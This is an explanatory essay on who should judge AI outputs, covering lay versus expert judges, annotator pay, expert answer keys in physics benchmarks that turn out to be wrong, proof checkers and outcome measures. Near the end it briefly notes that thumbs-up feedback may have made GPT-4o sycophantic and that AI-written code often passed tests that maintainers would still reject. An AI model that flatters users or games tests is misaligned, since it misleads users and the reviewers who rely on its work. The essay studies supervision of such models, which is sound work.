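Real lay judges can be better or much worse than the example assumes. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople rejected only 13% of the AI answers that physicians had graded as poor, so a majority vote would have accepted nearly all of them unless the rejections were concentrated on a few answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, each piece of inaccurate advice was accepted by at most 36% of people, so a majority vote would probably have caught every error. A developer can't tell in advance which case applies. The cheapest way to find out is probably to have experts check a small sample and see which answers the crowd misjudges.

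A developer can also estimate who the better judges are without an answer key, by looking at who tends to agree with whom. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people judging how well a virtual robot moved, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. Giving more weight to people who seemed reliable usually beat a plain majority vote, especially when error rates varied widely. But the method assumes that people make independent errors and that most of them share the right goal. If most of the crowd has the same bias, the method will treat the biased judgments as correct.

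Developers rarely pay for 25 votes on one answer, but the example still applies because a reward model averages single votes on many similar answers in much the same way.

### Errors, taste and polish

The case for experts is strongest where an answer can be wrong. If the developer cares about errors, a judge who misses most of them, as the non-physicians did with radiology reports, isn't worth hiring, however low the pay.

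Experts are a less obvious choice to judge fiction and pictures. Their taste may partly reflect the conventions of their training, and a publisher may care more about what the public enjoys.

The best argument for asking laypeople to judge AI output is that they are the audience for most of it. The usual objection is that they reward polish. This objection is much stronger for medical and legal answers than for stories, because smooth writing is part of what makes a thriller enjoyable but is little evidence that an answer about warfarin is right.

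The argument that the audience should judge quality also supports a narrower group of judges than developers usually hire. For example, a healthy crowdworker who imagines being ill is a layperson but not the audience for advice about chemotherapy.

### What expert judgment costs

The most practical argument against using experts is that they are scarce and expensive. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists, for tasks that can take several hours and on which the experts may still disagree.

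Careful judgments take time as well. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written legal work, taking up to 20 minutes per evaluation. At $400 an hour, 20 minutes costs about $133. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers' labels on one example cost about £0.41 in total, but marking the opinions in a short text is far easier than judging legal work.

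However, a large lay panel isn't necessarily a cheap substitute for experts. The general readers who compared passages of fiction earned about $15 an hour, so 25 of them would cost $375 for an hour's work. That is nearly as much as one attorney at the top rate would cost, and more than three software engineers would.

The top rates are also unusual. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay that AI training platforms advertise for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at the highest-paying platform and $24 at the lowest-paying. Some of that gap must reflect different jobs and qualifications. In China, *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots, paid two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour and undergraduates $7.

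Paying annotators more can buy better labels, but calling them experts doesn't guarantee good ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Students at a local university cost $68.75 per 100 examples and crowdworkers cost $40.98. The students were right 80.8% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English. A short test with known answers would have been a better way to choose annotators than asking about their expertise.

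### The move towards specialists

AI companies have been hiring more specialists anyway. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes an email telling staff that the company no longer needed most of its generalist tutors. At the same time, xAI announced that it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. The announcement doesn't show how many specialists xAI went on to hire.

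The firms that supply annotators have changed too. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, where many of the studies of laypeople recruited their judges. Professionals also helped write the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, and they had an average of 14 years' experience, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long report in Chinese on people who train AI, explains the reasons for the change. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be really useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can learn by trial and error. There is no equally objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down in detail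 what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 work on its platform each week.

An expert who compares two answers gives the developer one verdict. If the expert writes a rubric instead, a language model can apply it thousands of times, so even $400 an hour may be cheap. But the model will also repeat any mistake in the rubric.

The working conditions may not encourage careful thought. The same report describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project after losing her work to AI. Several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and nobody told her whose model it was or what the work was for. In Coyne's terms, she could hardly extend the designers' judgment without knowing who they were. Mercor also ended thousands of contracts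 and then offered similar work at lower pay, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. People who expect to lose a job within days have less reason to argue about a bad instruction.

### When the experts' answer key is wrong

So far, developers have used experts as the standard for judging everyone else. That becomes a problem once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the experts.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished problems with definite answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the area up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's.

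Older benchmarks have far worse problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists investigate why models lost marks on six widely used tests.

| Source of the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question or its answer key | 194 | 63% |
| The grading | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). These are the same number, about 0.136P, but the grading software gave the model no credit. In another case, a question about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

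The corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, from 32.3% to 87.5%. Most of that rise seems to come from better grading, because the model already scored 82.6% before the physicists repaired any questions. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be extremely hard, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists rejected 86 of those 202 questions (43%).

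The corrected scores may be slightly too high. For four of the six tests, the physicists rechecked only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they would have missed questions where the model made the same mistake as the answer key. Removing flawed questions also changes the test, so the scores before and after aren't strictly comparable.

As a model improves, its disagreements with the experts' answer key are more likely to be the key's mistakes. Suppose the key is right 90% of the time, the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and two wrong answers never match. If the model is right 60% of the time, it disagrees with the key on 46% of questions and is right in only 13% of those disagreements. If it is right 98% of the time, it disagrees on 12% and is right in 83% of them. A developer who still counts every disagreement as the model's error will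 then mostly be penalizing correct answers, and training on those penalties will teach the model to repeat the experts' mistakes.

The physicists could still tell who was right once they looked again, and checking a specific step is often easier than getting a whole calculation right. An AI can therefore be better than experts at producing answers while the experts can still judge those answers. Law professors, for example, used their own judgment when they preferred AI answers to their colleagues'. But experts can also be wrong to change their minds. Skin specialists gave up about a third of their correct answers when an AI assistant contradicted them. Being able to redo a calculation line by line gives physicists some protection that dermatologists looking at a photograph don't have.

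A second review also requires qualified reviewers. Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they didn't have enough physicists with the relevant expertise.

### Proof checkers and outcomes

Some mathematics no longer depends on an expert's verdict. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. Chandra and colleagues cite AI solutions to two famous problems, one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and one about percolation. Both have proofs of this kind.

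A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. In Lean's standard mathematics library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a careless statement about fractions can be true only because of that convention. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove but uninformative. Reading one statement is far less work than reading a proof of hundreds of pages, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

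Most of physics doesn't have this option yet, so Chandra and colleagues used a simpler method. They added specific values to each problem so that the answer was a hard-to-guess number, then compared the model's number with the correct one. This way, they didn't need a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. The method can't detect when a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, though that should be rare when the number is hard to guess.

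Outside mathematics, developers can sometimes measure the effects of an output instead of asking for opinions. For example, the law professors chose the answers they would rather give a student, but developers could test students a week later to see which answers had taught them more.

Outcomes are often slow to appear and noisy, however. If 10% of patients who follow one chatbot's advice end up in hospital, compared with 8% for another chatbot, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Expert opinion is often the only way to catch a harm before it happens. A pharmacologist, for example, could spot the dangerous advice about warfarin in a minute.

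Measuring an outcome replaces opinions about whether the AI succeeded, but someone still has to decide what should count as success. A thumbs-up is one kind of outcome, and it may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Passing the tests is an outcome for code, but maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed.

### What remains for human judges

Even where AI calculates better than any physicist, people still choose which calculations are worth doing. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents lack physicists' shared taste for interesting problems and, when asked to invent problems, dwell on details a person would find dull. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in physics and couldn't fully solve any of them, so scores above 85% on well-defined questions don't mean that agents can do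 research unaided.

People also have to state questions precisely and judge which is right when a good model and a good answer key disagree. This work suits specialists, and it is less work than marking every answer, as they once had to. It may get harder, because the easy disagreements will disappear first.

Whether a message comforted a patient or a reader enjoyed a story depends on that patient or reader. A model may learn to predict these reactions very well, but developers will still need real patients and readers to check the predictions. Greater accuracy also doesn't give a model a representative panel's authority to decide how a chatbot should handle a political dispute.

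None of these methods works well for advice that is too hard for experts to check, that no program can verify, and that has no measurable result until it is too late, such as, perhaps, a 20-year plan for reorganizing a hospital. Researchers hope that debate and other kinds of help will let weaker judges supervise stronger models on such questions, but they can measure whether the help works only on questions whose answers they can already find. The physics tests show that even those answers can be wrong, and that finding the mistake sometimes takes a model better than the experts.
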